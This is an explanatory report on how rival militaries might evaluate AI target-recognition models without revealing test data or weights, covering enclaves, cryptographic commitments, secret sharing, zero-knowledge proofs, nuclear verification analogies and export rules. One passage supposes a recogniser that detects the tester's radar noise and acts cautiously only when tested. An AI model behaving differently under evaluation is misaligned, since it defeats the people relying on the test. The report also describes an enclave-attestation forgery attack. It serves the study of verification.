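OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a tiny test that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public language model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the partners took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. The computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

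The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it does not publish. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the testers could not see the weights.

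Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not the model. The pilot also had gaps that would matter if the two sides were rivals. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source functions was too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the enclave's report. A tester who suspected Google of cheating would have had little independent evidence that it was not.

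The nearest civilian equivalent of a test on hidden pictures is in medicine. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that medical AI models can now be tested on hospitals' patient data in a protected cloud environment that exposes neither the data nor the model's code. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and data owners.

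Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same language models with and without protection on the same machine. Protection reduced speed by 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection works. In the pilots, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

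*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested an older design, in which the enclave provides proof after a test. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on an 8-billion-weight Llama model inside an Amazon enclave. The enclave had no graphics processor, and processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from the slower processor, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory, and it scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent uncompressed. A tester who compressed a model this way would be measuring a slightly different model from the one in use.

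When the test ends, the enclave signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. Anyone who later runs the model in another enclave can have that enclave check the model's hash against the record before the model answers anything. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

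### Breaking an enclave

Trask and colleagues argue that an outsider's data is safe unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude, and that even an operator who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues challenged that in *TEE.fail* (2025). They built a probe for under $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory. The chips they attacked always encrypt the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text, so a probe can recognise repeated values without the key. The researchers used these patterns to extract signing keys that let them forge an enclave's report.

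Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attacks of this kind. A cloud company's customers may accept that, since the company would ruin its business if it attacked them. But an intelligence service with a rival's launcher recogniser in its own building would have a strong reason to try such an attack.

### Fixing the test in advance with a commitment

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust in a machine. The simplest tool is a commitment, a fingerprint that a party publishes before the test. A computes

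c = H(r ‖ T)

where T is the test set, r is a long random number, ‖ means that A joins the two together, and H is a public hash function. A publishes c and keeps r and T. The fingerprint tells B nothing useful, because B cannot guess r. If A later shows r and T to anyone, they can recompute the hash and confirm that the test set has not changed, since nobody knows how to find a different set with the same fingerprint.

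B can commit to its weights in the same way. If both fingerprints are public before the test, A cannot swap in harder pictures after seeing how B's recogniser behaves, and B cannot secretly retrain it between the test and the announcement.

A can also commit to each picture separately, hash the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat this with the results until one fingerprint remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets A reveal one picture out of 10,000 and prove that it belongs to the set by showing about 14 other fingerprints. B could then ask to see a random sample. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one wrong label about 95 percent of the time. To choose the sample fairly, each side can commit to a random number, and then both can reveal their numbers and add them.

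Researchers have designed commitments for nuclear rivals too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a warhead-tracking prototype that lets inspectors check treaty compliance without seeing sensitive operational data. Two countries may each suspect that the other's hash function has a hidden weakness, so the prototype combines hash functions, including GOST, the Russian standard.

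### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

A commitment fixes the inputs, but someone still has to run the recogniser on the pictures. In secure multi-party computation, A and B run it together, each on its own computers.

Suppose a pixel has the value x = 7, and numbers wrap round at 97 as the hours on a clock do at 12. A picks a random number, say 60, keeps it, and sends B 44. The two shares add up to 104, which wraps round to 7. B sees only 44, which would have been just as likely for any other pixel value. B splits each weight w in the same way and sends A one share.

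To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares. Multiplication takes preparation. The two computers first create shares of random numbers a and b and of their product, c = ab. They then reveal d = x − a and e = w − b, which disclose nothing about x or w because a and b are random. Each side can now work out its share of the answer from

wx = c + db + ea + de

A neural network consists mostly of such sums and products. The remaining steps, such as finding which vehicle type has the highest score, need comparisons, which take more elaborate protocols. At the end, the computers combine only the shares of the final result.

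Homomorphic encryption, a related method, scrambles numbers so that someone without the key can add and multiply them, and the key's owner can unscramble the answer. Zhicong Huang, Wen-jie Lu and colleagues combined it with secret sharing in *Cheetah* (2022). They ran ResNet-50, a widely used image recogniser with about 26 million weights, on one picture in under 2.5 minutes over a simulated long-distance connection, with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. At that rate, a test on 3,000 pictures would take about five days and 7 terabytes of traffic, which a government could easily manage.

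Cheetah protects each side only if both follow the protocol. A dishonest participant might send false shares to change the result or learn more than it should. Stronger protocols detect this but need more computation and communication. B can also feed in any weights it likes, unless the two sides compute the weights' hash inside the protocol and compare it with B's commitment.

### Proving a score

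A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. B could use one to prove that it knows weights that match a published fingerprint, and that a model with those weights gives the stated answers on a given set of pictures. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof covers exactly the computation that the parties encoded, and that checking a proof takes little computation while producing it is the bottleneck.

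*ZKTorch* (2025) reports proof times for image recognisers on one server with 64 processing threads and 4 terabytes of memory. Proving a single run of ResNet-50 on a 224-by-224-pixel picture took 6,270 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters), and checking the proof took 63 seconds. Proofs for 3,000 pictures would therefore take one server 218 days, and A would need another two days to check them. Proving a run of RetinaNet, which finds objects in a larger scene instead of naming one object per picture, took nearly 15 hours per picture. The method rounds the network's numbers, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly, from 76.5 to 76.0 percent.

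Proofs would take less time with small radar pictures. A 128-by-128-pixel picture has a third as many pixels as the one in ZKTorch's test, which might bring 3,000 proofs down to about 70 days. Provers are also getting faster. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) split the computation into sections, proved them at the same time and linked the partial proofs, which made proving up to 3.25 times as fast as with an earlier method on three image networks. But proving still takes far longer than running the model. Before *zkComposer*'s improvement, a proof for GPT-2 on 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, while the model's own answer took less than a tenth of a second.

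The larger difficulty is that the party making the proof normally has to see the input. Sanjaya and colleagues assume that the client knows the model's architecture and sends its query to the company that runs the model. In a military test, B would have to receive A's launcher pictures to prove how its recogniser handled them, and B could then train on them.

B could instead test its recogniser on its own pictures and prove the score. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes research on verifiable testing, which certifies a model's accuracy without revealing the model or the data. A would learn that B's committed weights scored 99 percent on B's committed pictures, but B could have chosen easy pictures. *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (2022), by Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh, offers a way to include A's pictures, in which several parties jointly prove a statement about secrets that they don't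 show each other. Full protection against cheating partners only doubled the proving time, but the computations were much smaller than ResNet-50.

A proof can also certify a property of a network instead of its score. *Certified but Private* (2026) does this for networks that read handwritten digits. For networks with two or three layers of 20 units, each proof took about 20 to 105 seconds. Such properties usually concern small changes to a picture, for example that slightly brighter pixels cannot make the network read a 3 as an 8. Proving them gives little evidence of whether a network would recognize a launcher under netting.

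| Method | What stays hidden | What A and B must trust | Cost for 3,000 pictures with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | A's pictures and B's weights | The chip maker and whoever can touch the machine | A few percent more than an ordinary test |
| Secret sharing (Cheetah) | A's pictures and B's weights | That both sides follow the protocol | About 5 days and 7 terabytes of traffic |
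| Zero-knowledge proof by B (ZKTorch) | B's weights only | The mathematics and the encoding of the test | About 218 days on one server |

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Nuclear inspectors face a physical version of the problem when a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads. They have to confirm that each object is a real warhead without learning its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

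The inspector starts with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It might come from a deployed missile that the inspector picked at random, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The inspector then tests whether another object matches the template.

The host, the country that owns the warheads, sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. Dense or thick parts let fewer neutrons through, so the pattern of counts would reveal the design. To hide it, the host secretly loads each detector with counts before the inspector arrives. If the template lets n_i neutrons reach detector i, the host preloads N − n_i, where N is a total that both sides have agreed. Suppose the object being tested lets m_i neutrons through. The detector then shows

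(N − n_i) + m_i

If the object matches the template, m_i equals n_i and every detector shows N. The inspector sees a flat, featureless pattern.

Random variation could still reveal the warhead's design, because counts usually vary more at detectors that receive more neutrons. The host therefore draws each preload at random from a Poisson distribution, the same distribution that neutron counts follow. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, with a mean equal to the sum of their means. Every detector's total then varies around N by about √N, whatever the warhead looks like, which is about 100 counts for N = 10,000. If a fake let through 3,500 neutrons where the template lets through 3,000, its detector would show about 10,500, far outside the usual variation.

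The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for the real template and another for a fake. The inspector counters this by choosing at random which set goes behind which object. If the sets are swapped, both patterns come out wrong, so the host has only a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in a single round. The chance of escaping detection in ten rounds with fresh detectors is less than one in a thousand. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version with photographic film, which the host exposes in advance with the template's negative image, so that a matching object turns the film an even grey.

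*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working system built by the Princeton group. Its detectors hold droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side has to worry about a hidden switch in the other's circuits. The group showed that the system could tell whether two test objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian (2018) tested an approach that measures how specific isotopes absorb and re-emit gamma rays. A foil whose composition only the host knows sits in the beam's path and masks the reading.

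The protection fails when the objects differ, because the deviations show where they differ. An honest host could therefore reveal part of a warhead's design by placing it slightly crooked.

This protocol checks whether two things are the same, and cannot measure how well a recogniser performs. But A also needs a check of that kind, to know whether the weights in the test are the ones in B's drones.

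### Whose machine runs the test?

The enclaves in the pilots ran on chips designed by Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies. China's armed forces would be unlikely to put a fielded recogniser into one of these chips, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to put its signatures into a processor from Hygon, a Chinese company that offers a similar protected mode. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' enclaves and letting each party choose which result to believe. But every enclave would then hold both sides' secrets, with A's pictures in a Chinese chip and B's weights in an American one, so each secret would be only as safe as the weakest enclave.

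A neutral country could host a single machine under joint guard, which would make a memory probe harder to attach but would not protect against a flaw the manufacturer had built in. Secret sharing avoids this problem because each side uses its own computers, which is worth a few days of computing. For rivals, it looks more promising than an enclave, provided they use a version that detects cheating.

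### Is the tested model the one on the drone?

B could submit a careful recogniser for the test and field an aggressive one. Commitments partly address this problem. B's fingerprint should cover the weights, the threshold and the software that prepares the radar picture, since changing any of them changes which lorries the drone marks. If the fingerprint left out the threshold, for example, B could pass the test with a strict one and fly with a loose one.

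A would then have to compare the fingerprint with real drones. As with the warhead template, an inspector could pick a drone at random from an operational unit. A reading device would compute the hash of the drone's software and report only whether it matched the fingerprint. Both sides would need to trust the device, which is simpler to inspect than a whole server.

The match would hold only at the time of inspection, because B can replace the weights in minutes once the inspector leaves. A dismantled warhead takes far longer to rebuild. Drones could keep a signed record of the software they had loaded, as in Schnabl and colleagues' car example. If B's drone hit one of A's lorries in a crisis, B could show that the drone had been running the tested software, which would support a claim of error rather than deliberate attack. But B controls the drone's hardware and could falsify the record,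 and A might recover the weights from the wreck.

Ukrainian developers frequently retrain their detectors as Russian crews change their vehicles, and every new version would need a new test.

### Is the hidden test fair?

B could check a random sample from the Merkle tree to see whether A had mislabelled many of the hidden pictures. A loses little by revealing lorry pictures, because anyone can photograph a lorry, but every launcher picture it reveals discloses something sensitive. B can therefore check the part of the test on civilian vehicles, which matters most for safety. B could also contribute half of the lorry pictures, and the program could combine the two halves without showing either side the other's.

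A test can also be unfair by accident. A's pictures come from A's radar, which differs in band, resolution and noise from the radar on B's drone, so the recogniser might fail because it was not trained on such pictures. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a change of radar band alone lowered recognition scores, and a change of viewing angle or scene lowered them far more. If A gave B's engineers a radar setting to imitate, the test would be fairer but would reveal something about A's radar.

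The difference between the radars also helps a dishonest B. A recogniser that can detect from the noise that a picture came from A's radar can behave cautiously on the test and normally in flight. Every scheme in the table would certify the cautious score, because the submitted weights did produce it.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B's recogniser is good, wrongly marking 2 lorries in 10,000, or bad, wrongly marking 30 in 10,000. A tests it on 3,000 lorries and allows no mistakes. The good recogniser makes 0.6 mistakes on average, so it passes only 55 percent of the time. The bad one makes 9 on average and almost never passes. A pass is nearly conclusive evidence that the recogniser is good, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it is bad, because a good recogniser often fails too.

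Allowing up to two mistakes makes the result more useful. The good recogniser then passes 98 percent of the time and the bad one 0.6 percent. A pass raises A's confidence that the recogniser is good from 50 to 99 percent, and a failure lowers it to 2 percent. The guarantee is weaker, however, because two mistakes in 3,000 rule out only error rates above about 2 in 1,000, while no mistakes would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

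These figures apply only to the submitted weights and to conditions like those in the pictures. If A believes there is a one-in-five chance that B's drones carry different software, which the test did not examine, a pass gives A about 90 percent confidence in the fielded drones instead of 99. Better inspection of the drones would raise that figure noticeably, but more pictures would not.

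## Could any test asset be given to a rival without adding to its capability?

A hidden test between rivals requires trusted machines, inspectors and long negotiations. Country A could avoid most of that if it could give country B an asset that made B's drones safer but no better at finding launchers. Governments share tests mostly with allies, and export rules restrict most of what they could share with anyone else.

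### How allies share tests

The International Test and Evaluation Program, which Congress approved in 2001, lets American and foreign forces use each other's ranges and test together. *International Test and Evaluation Program*, by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, lists 12 bilateral and two multilateral memorandums in fiscal year 2024. According to DOT&E, one multilateral memorandum joins the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the other joins it with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The memorandums set general terms, and separate agreements cover each project, with 33 in effect that year.

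In 22 of the 33 cases, one country uses another's test range or laboratory. The visitor brings its own equipment and takes the results home. Germany, for example, tests a new assault rifle in desert, cold and tropical conditions at American sites. Visitors pay for each use, so allies don't have to agree on a joint budget first (Stanley-Lockman, 2021, *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*).

One agreement with Canada works much like sequestered testing. An American research jet carrying simulators of anti-ship missiles flies against Canadian warships off Hawaii, and the ships try to mislead them. Canada learns whether its defences work without receiving the simulators.

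Countries share test tools less often. In 2020 the US Army agreed to transfer measuring instruments and software to a German robotics centre in Koblenz for three years, so that Germany could test autonomous vehicles with standard procedures and data analysis. A working group with Italy exchanges procedures for testing uncrewed vehicles, including armed ones. None of the 33 project descriptions mentions handing over labelled target images or a signature library. Stanley-Lockman suggested in 2021 that these agreements could show how willing allies were to exchange data for AI testing, which implies that their willingness could not be assumed.

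DOT&E describes the programme's purpose as speeding up the development and fielding of advanced military technology, and the programme is not designed to separate safety from capability. When a test at an American base reveals a fault in a Dutch F-35, both countries want the aircraft to become safer and more effective. A rival would get both benefits from the same test, but the United States would want to provide only the safety benefit.

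### What the export rules forbid

*The United States Munitions List* (2022), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers weapons, related technical data and services. A table from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, puts weapons trainers and simulators in Category IX of the list. An older version of that category, reproduced by the software company Deltek, also named software and databases that simulate battle management, test scenarios and weapons effects. Some software for military training equipment falls under the Commerce Department's separate dual-use rules, according to *Classification Details*.

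The munitions rules were written mainly for hardware and fit labelled pictures less neatly. The State Department's definition of technical data includes information required to design, develop, operate or test a weapon. A library of launcher signatures that engineers need to build or test a missile's seeker would probably count. Public-domain information does not count, so anyone may send a copy of MSTAR abroad.

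The same regulations treat helping a foreign force to test a weapon as a controlled service. If American testers ran a Chinese drone's recogniser on pictures they kept secret and returned only a score, they might need a licence even though they shared no pictures. US policy is to refuse such licences for China. This rule would affect most of the withholding schemes, because it restricts the help itself and not just the transfer of data.

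Many other countries follow the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. Its members include Russia but not China. The list includes equipment for simulating military scenarios, and software specially designed for military use that models or evaluates weapons. Each member applies the list through its own laws. A separate group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers databases for analysing how to reduce a missile's signature. Those databases help to hide missiles, so they serve a different purpose from a library of tank signatures used to find tanks.

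China's regulation on dual-use items covers goods, technologies and services that could add to military potential, including "relevant technical reference and other data", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries also proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a separate catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of AI agents that serve national defence and of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that exports of models with 2 trillion or more weights could need permission.

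In July, Chinese regulators were considering controls on training data as well, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). The public descriptions of the October draft mention models trained on sensitive data but not the data itself. But a government that refuses to export a model because it was trained on such data is unlikely to hand over the data.

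AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that, under the draft, installing a restricted model overseas would count as an export, but answering foreign users' queries through an online interface would not. A Chinese developer that sent a restricted model to an American laboratory for testing would therefore be exporting it. The developer could instead keep the model in China and let the laboratory send it questions, but those questions would then be on Chinese computers.

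Technology already published as open source or in academic papers falls outside the draft catalogue, according to the official notice, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (新华网, 2026). Since 16 October, exporters have had to register the listed technologies, a requirement that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). These exceptions might allow a shared testing standard, but they would not permit exports of anything on the banned list.

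### What researchers have proposed for rivals

Bucknall and colleagues rank joint evaluation as harder for rivals than verification or written protocols, for several reasons. Verification checks a claim that the owner has already made, so the parties can limit it to facts that all of them know. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, so they need not reveal much.

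Bucknall and colleagues think joint evaluations are unlikely to advance the most capable systems directly, because a test measures a system without improving it. Developers might compete to raise their scores on a difficult benchmark, but that could be useful if the benchmark measured safety.

They worry more about helping a rival catch up. Evaluators use techniques that draw out a system's best performance, and the same techniques improve the system in ordinary use. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" raised language models' scores on many tasks and later became part of some models' standing instructions. Even without such techniques, a numerical measure of a dangerous capability gives a developer something to aim for. They expect tests of non-sensitive capabilities to cause less trouble.

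How much an evaluation exposes depends on what it tests. Testing a model's ability to mount cyberattacks may require secret knowledge, but testing whether it produces false or biased statements does not. There are also early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private.

They see a limited risk of deliberate harm in jointly built benchmarks and a greater risk in joint testing exercises, where each side may need privileged access to the other's models and test systems.

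Bucknall and colleagues were considering general AI safety research, and some of this reasoning is weaker for weapons that recognise targets. A recogniser's owner can improve it directly by training it on a labelled test set. The finding that joint benchmarks pose limited risk covers only sabotage, not added capability. The risk of sabotage may also be higher for target pictures. If B contributed half of a joint set and labelled some of its own launchers as lorries, an American recogniser trained on the set could learn to ignore them. A could catch this by checking the labels, but only if it already knew what B's launchers looked like.

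### What the unofficial dialogue asked for

Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe have agreed on some principles for testing military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington research organisation CNAS, describes a white paper that took nearly two years of discussion. The participants spoke as private experts, so the white paper binds no government. Earlier meetings included academics and former officials, some of them from Russia.

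*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, validation and verification) lists 22 practices, four of which deal with data, edge cases and simulation. It recommends collecting test data under conditions as close as possible to those of real operations. Synthetic data can fill the gap when real data is scarce, either because there are few chances to observe military targets or because an adversary prevents it. The paper also says armies should track where their data came from and who has handled it, test edge cases, failsafe modes and the accuracy of their simulators, and keep managing data after a system enters service.

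None of the practices involves a state giving another its test data. States should instead share lessons, consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and publish parts of their testing processes where national security allows. Those parts include documentation standards and the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test should be. Publishing these is similar to sending a recipe for a test set and has the same drawbacks.

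The recommendation on realistic data is hard to follow where rivals most need such data. To test whether its drones can tell A's launchers from A's lorries, B needs real pictures of the launchers, or at least a few to check synthetic pictures against, but A tries to hide its launchers.

There appears to be no published case of rival armed forces testing an AI system under a withholding scheme, and no detailed official proposal for one. In the closest civilian example, Chinese and Russian firms have taken part in American face recognition tests. Rivals have gone further in the nuclear field. In August 2000, American scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory showed a Russian delegation a machine that measured a secret plutonium component from a weapon. Its electronics hid the measurements and displayed only a green or red light for each agreed property.

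That demonstration was narrower than a drone test would be. It showed whether an object had certain properties, such as containing plutonium, that did not depend on weather, terrain or software updates. The United States also owned the object, the machine and the building, so Russia had to trust that the lights meant what the Americans said they did.

China and the United States are working on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Chan. This could help after a drone strikes the wrong lorry, but not with testing the drone beforehand.

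### The argument that no asset is safe

Someone who opposes any sharing could argue as follows.

1. A useful test carries information about the task that the weapon has to perform.
2. That information can guide the weapon's training.
3. The recipient does not already have the information.
4. The recipient is able to use it.

So any useful test given to a rival adds to the rival's capability. The reasoning resembles a standard result about the value of information. Let a stand for a choice that B has to make, such as which recogniser to field or which pictures to collect next, and let U(a) be how effective the resulting weapon is. If T is the information in the test asset, then

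E_T[max_a E(U(a) | T)] ≥ max_a E(U(a))

The left side is B's expected effectiveness if it sees T before choosing, averaged over everything T might contain. The right side is its expected effectiveness if it chooses without T. The left side can't be smaller, because B is free to ignore T. The two are equal only if the choice B had already planned would still be at least as good as any other, whatever T contained.

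The formula defines a safe gift as one that changes what B does about accidents without giving B a better way to find and destroy targets. It assumes that T is accurate and that B understands it, and it does not account for the size of any gain in B's capability. An advantage of a tenth of a percentage point would violate the condition, although A might gladly accept that gain in exchange for fewer accidents.

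### A bare score

A single score seems to carry too little information to guide training. One pass-or-fail result holds at most one bit, and B could not work out from it how to adjust millions of weights.

But B can use the result to choose between recognisers it has already trained. Suppose B has several versions and expects each to find 80 percent of A's launchers, give or take 3 points. A tests one version on hidden launcher pictures and tells B only whether it found more than 80 percent. If it did, B fields that version and can expect it to find about 82.4 percent. If it didn't, B fields an untested version and expects 80 percent. On average, B ends up with 81.2 percent, a gain of 1.2 points from one bit. An exact score for that version would add nothing, because B would make the same choice. If A returned exact scores for ten versions, B could field the best and expect a gain of about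 4.6 points.

These figures assume that the score is precise and that B has no other way to compare its versions. If B already had good pictures of A's launchers, the gain would shrink towards zero. A can limit the gain by testing only one version, and only once, or by leaving the launcher result out of the announcement. A score alone still adds something, but a developer with several months to spare could probably gain more by improving its own data.

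The Pentagon has recently acted as if even summaries of test results were dangerous. On 30 July 2026 its testing office, DOT&E, removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, an American watchdog group. One of the reports describes the test programme with allies. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses.

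This is only weak evidence about sharing scores with a rival. The reports describe faults in American weapons that an enemy could exploit, whereas A's score would describe B's own recogniser. Critics also suspect the Pentagon wanted to hide poor results from the public. POGO argues that the law requires the office to publish the reports, and found that many were still available in August to anyone who knew their web addresses.

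### Signatures of the recipient's own vehicles

Radar pictures of B's own tanks would barely improve B's recognisers but could help B hide the tanks, as with a library of Chinese tanks held by China. A could limit the damage by blurring the pictures. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited radar to a resolution of three metres, at which a seven-metre tank is two or three pixels long. B would learn little about A's best radars from pictures that coarse, but its engineers could not use them to test a vehicle recogniser.

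A would also get little safety in return. A wants B's drones to leave its fuel lorries alone, and pictures of B's tanks can't be used to test that. They might help B's drones avoid attacking B's own troops, but A has no reason to help with that. The gift adds little to B's ability to attack, mainly because it contains little that B needs.

### Data that is already public

With public data, the premise that the recipient lacks the information seems plainly false, since another copy of MSTAR would give China nothing.

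But an organised collection can be worth more than its scattered parts. Suppose 5 percent of the pictures in a public set of 20,000 have wrong labels, and A sends B a list of the 1,000 corrections, which might take up only a few kilobytes. At five seconds a picture, B's staff would need about 28 hours to check the set themselves, so the list saves them a few days of one person's work. In general, an asset made from public material can't save B more than the cost and time of repeating the work. That can be very little, or months if the work involved searching millions of frames for rare conditions.

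The bigger problem is that B may already have trained on a public test, which makes it a poor test. A could prevent this by making new pictures and keeping them secret until the test, but B would then receive something it did not have.

A state publishing data for the first time cannot argue that the data is already public and so adds nothing to a rival's capability. MSTAR was public when Chinese researchers downloaded it, but only because the United States had decided to release it.

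### When the recipient cannot use the asset

An asset also adds nothing if B lacks the engineers, drones or computers to use it. A country with no drone programme could do little with a detailed combat simulator. This is seldom true of major rivals. Chinese researchers nearly matched American results on MSTAR by 2016, and an agent can learn simple air combat on a few desktop processors.

B may also become able to use the asset later, or pass it to somebody who already can. Some assets lose value quickly, such as footage of vehicles that crews keep modifying. A could wait until its vehicles had changed before sharing old footage, but the footage would then be less useful for testing B's current drones against A's current vehicles.

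### A test of whether a weapon stops on command

The safest test to give a rival is probably one that does not involve recognising targets. Suppose A sends B a written procedure for checking that a drone breaks off an attack when its operator tells it to. B's crew flies the drone at 30 metres per second towards an empty shipping container. The operator sends the stop command when the drone is 900, 300 and 90 metres away, which leaves 30, 10 and 3 seconds before impact. The crew records whether the drone turns away, how long it takes to respond and where it goes next.

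The drone's score is the share of attacks it abandons in time. If it abandons all 300 of 300 attacks in time, B can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100 in those conditions. B can fly these tests with an unarmed drone, and the container does not need to look like a launcher. The model practices from the unofficial dialogue already recommend testing failsafe modes and operators' ability to supervise a weapon.

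The first two premises still hold here, but they no longer give A a reason to withhold the test. The test does carry information about a task, and B could use the score as a reward to train its drone. A would welcome this, because the drone would get better at stopping. The test wouldn't affect B's choices about its recogniser, since the procedure contains no pictures or signatures.

The strongest reply is that a drone its owner can reliably call back is a more useful weapon. B's commanders might launch it earlier, on a doubtful report, knowing they would have time to cancel, and they might send it closer to their own troops. Locks on nuclear weapons had a similar effect. The United States developed them partly because it kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe and wanted to be sure nobody could use them without American permission. The locks made it easier to keep the weapons near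 the front, though they did not make them more powerful.

A fast, reliable radio link can carry orders other than "stop". If B shortened the delay between the operator's command and the drone's response, the operator could also redirect the drone to a new target sooner. That gain would come from B's work on the link, not from any secret in the test, since B's engineers could devise the procedure themselves. By sharing the test, A would mostly give them a reason to run it and a common standard for reporting the results.

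Deciding what the drone should do when it loses the link is harder. For safety, it should probably give up the attack, because nobody can stop it any more. But A could then defeat B's drones by jamming their radios, so B has a strong military reason to let them continue. The British government has asked companies working with Ukrainian data for drones that keep working without a radio link. A could safely send B a test that rewarded drones for giving up when jammed, because a drone trained to pass it would be easier to defeat, but for the same reason B would probably not use it.

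Stopping on command while the link works does not have this conflict, because an army wants to be able to call off its own attacks. But passing a test of this would not show whether the drone can tell a launcher from a fuel lorry, and the command protects the lorry only if the operator notices the mistake in time.
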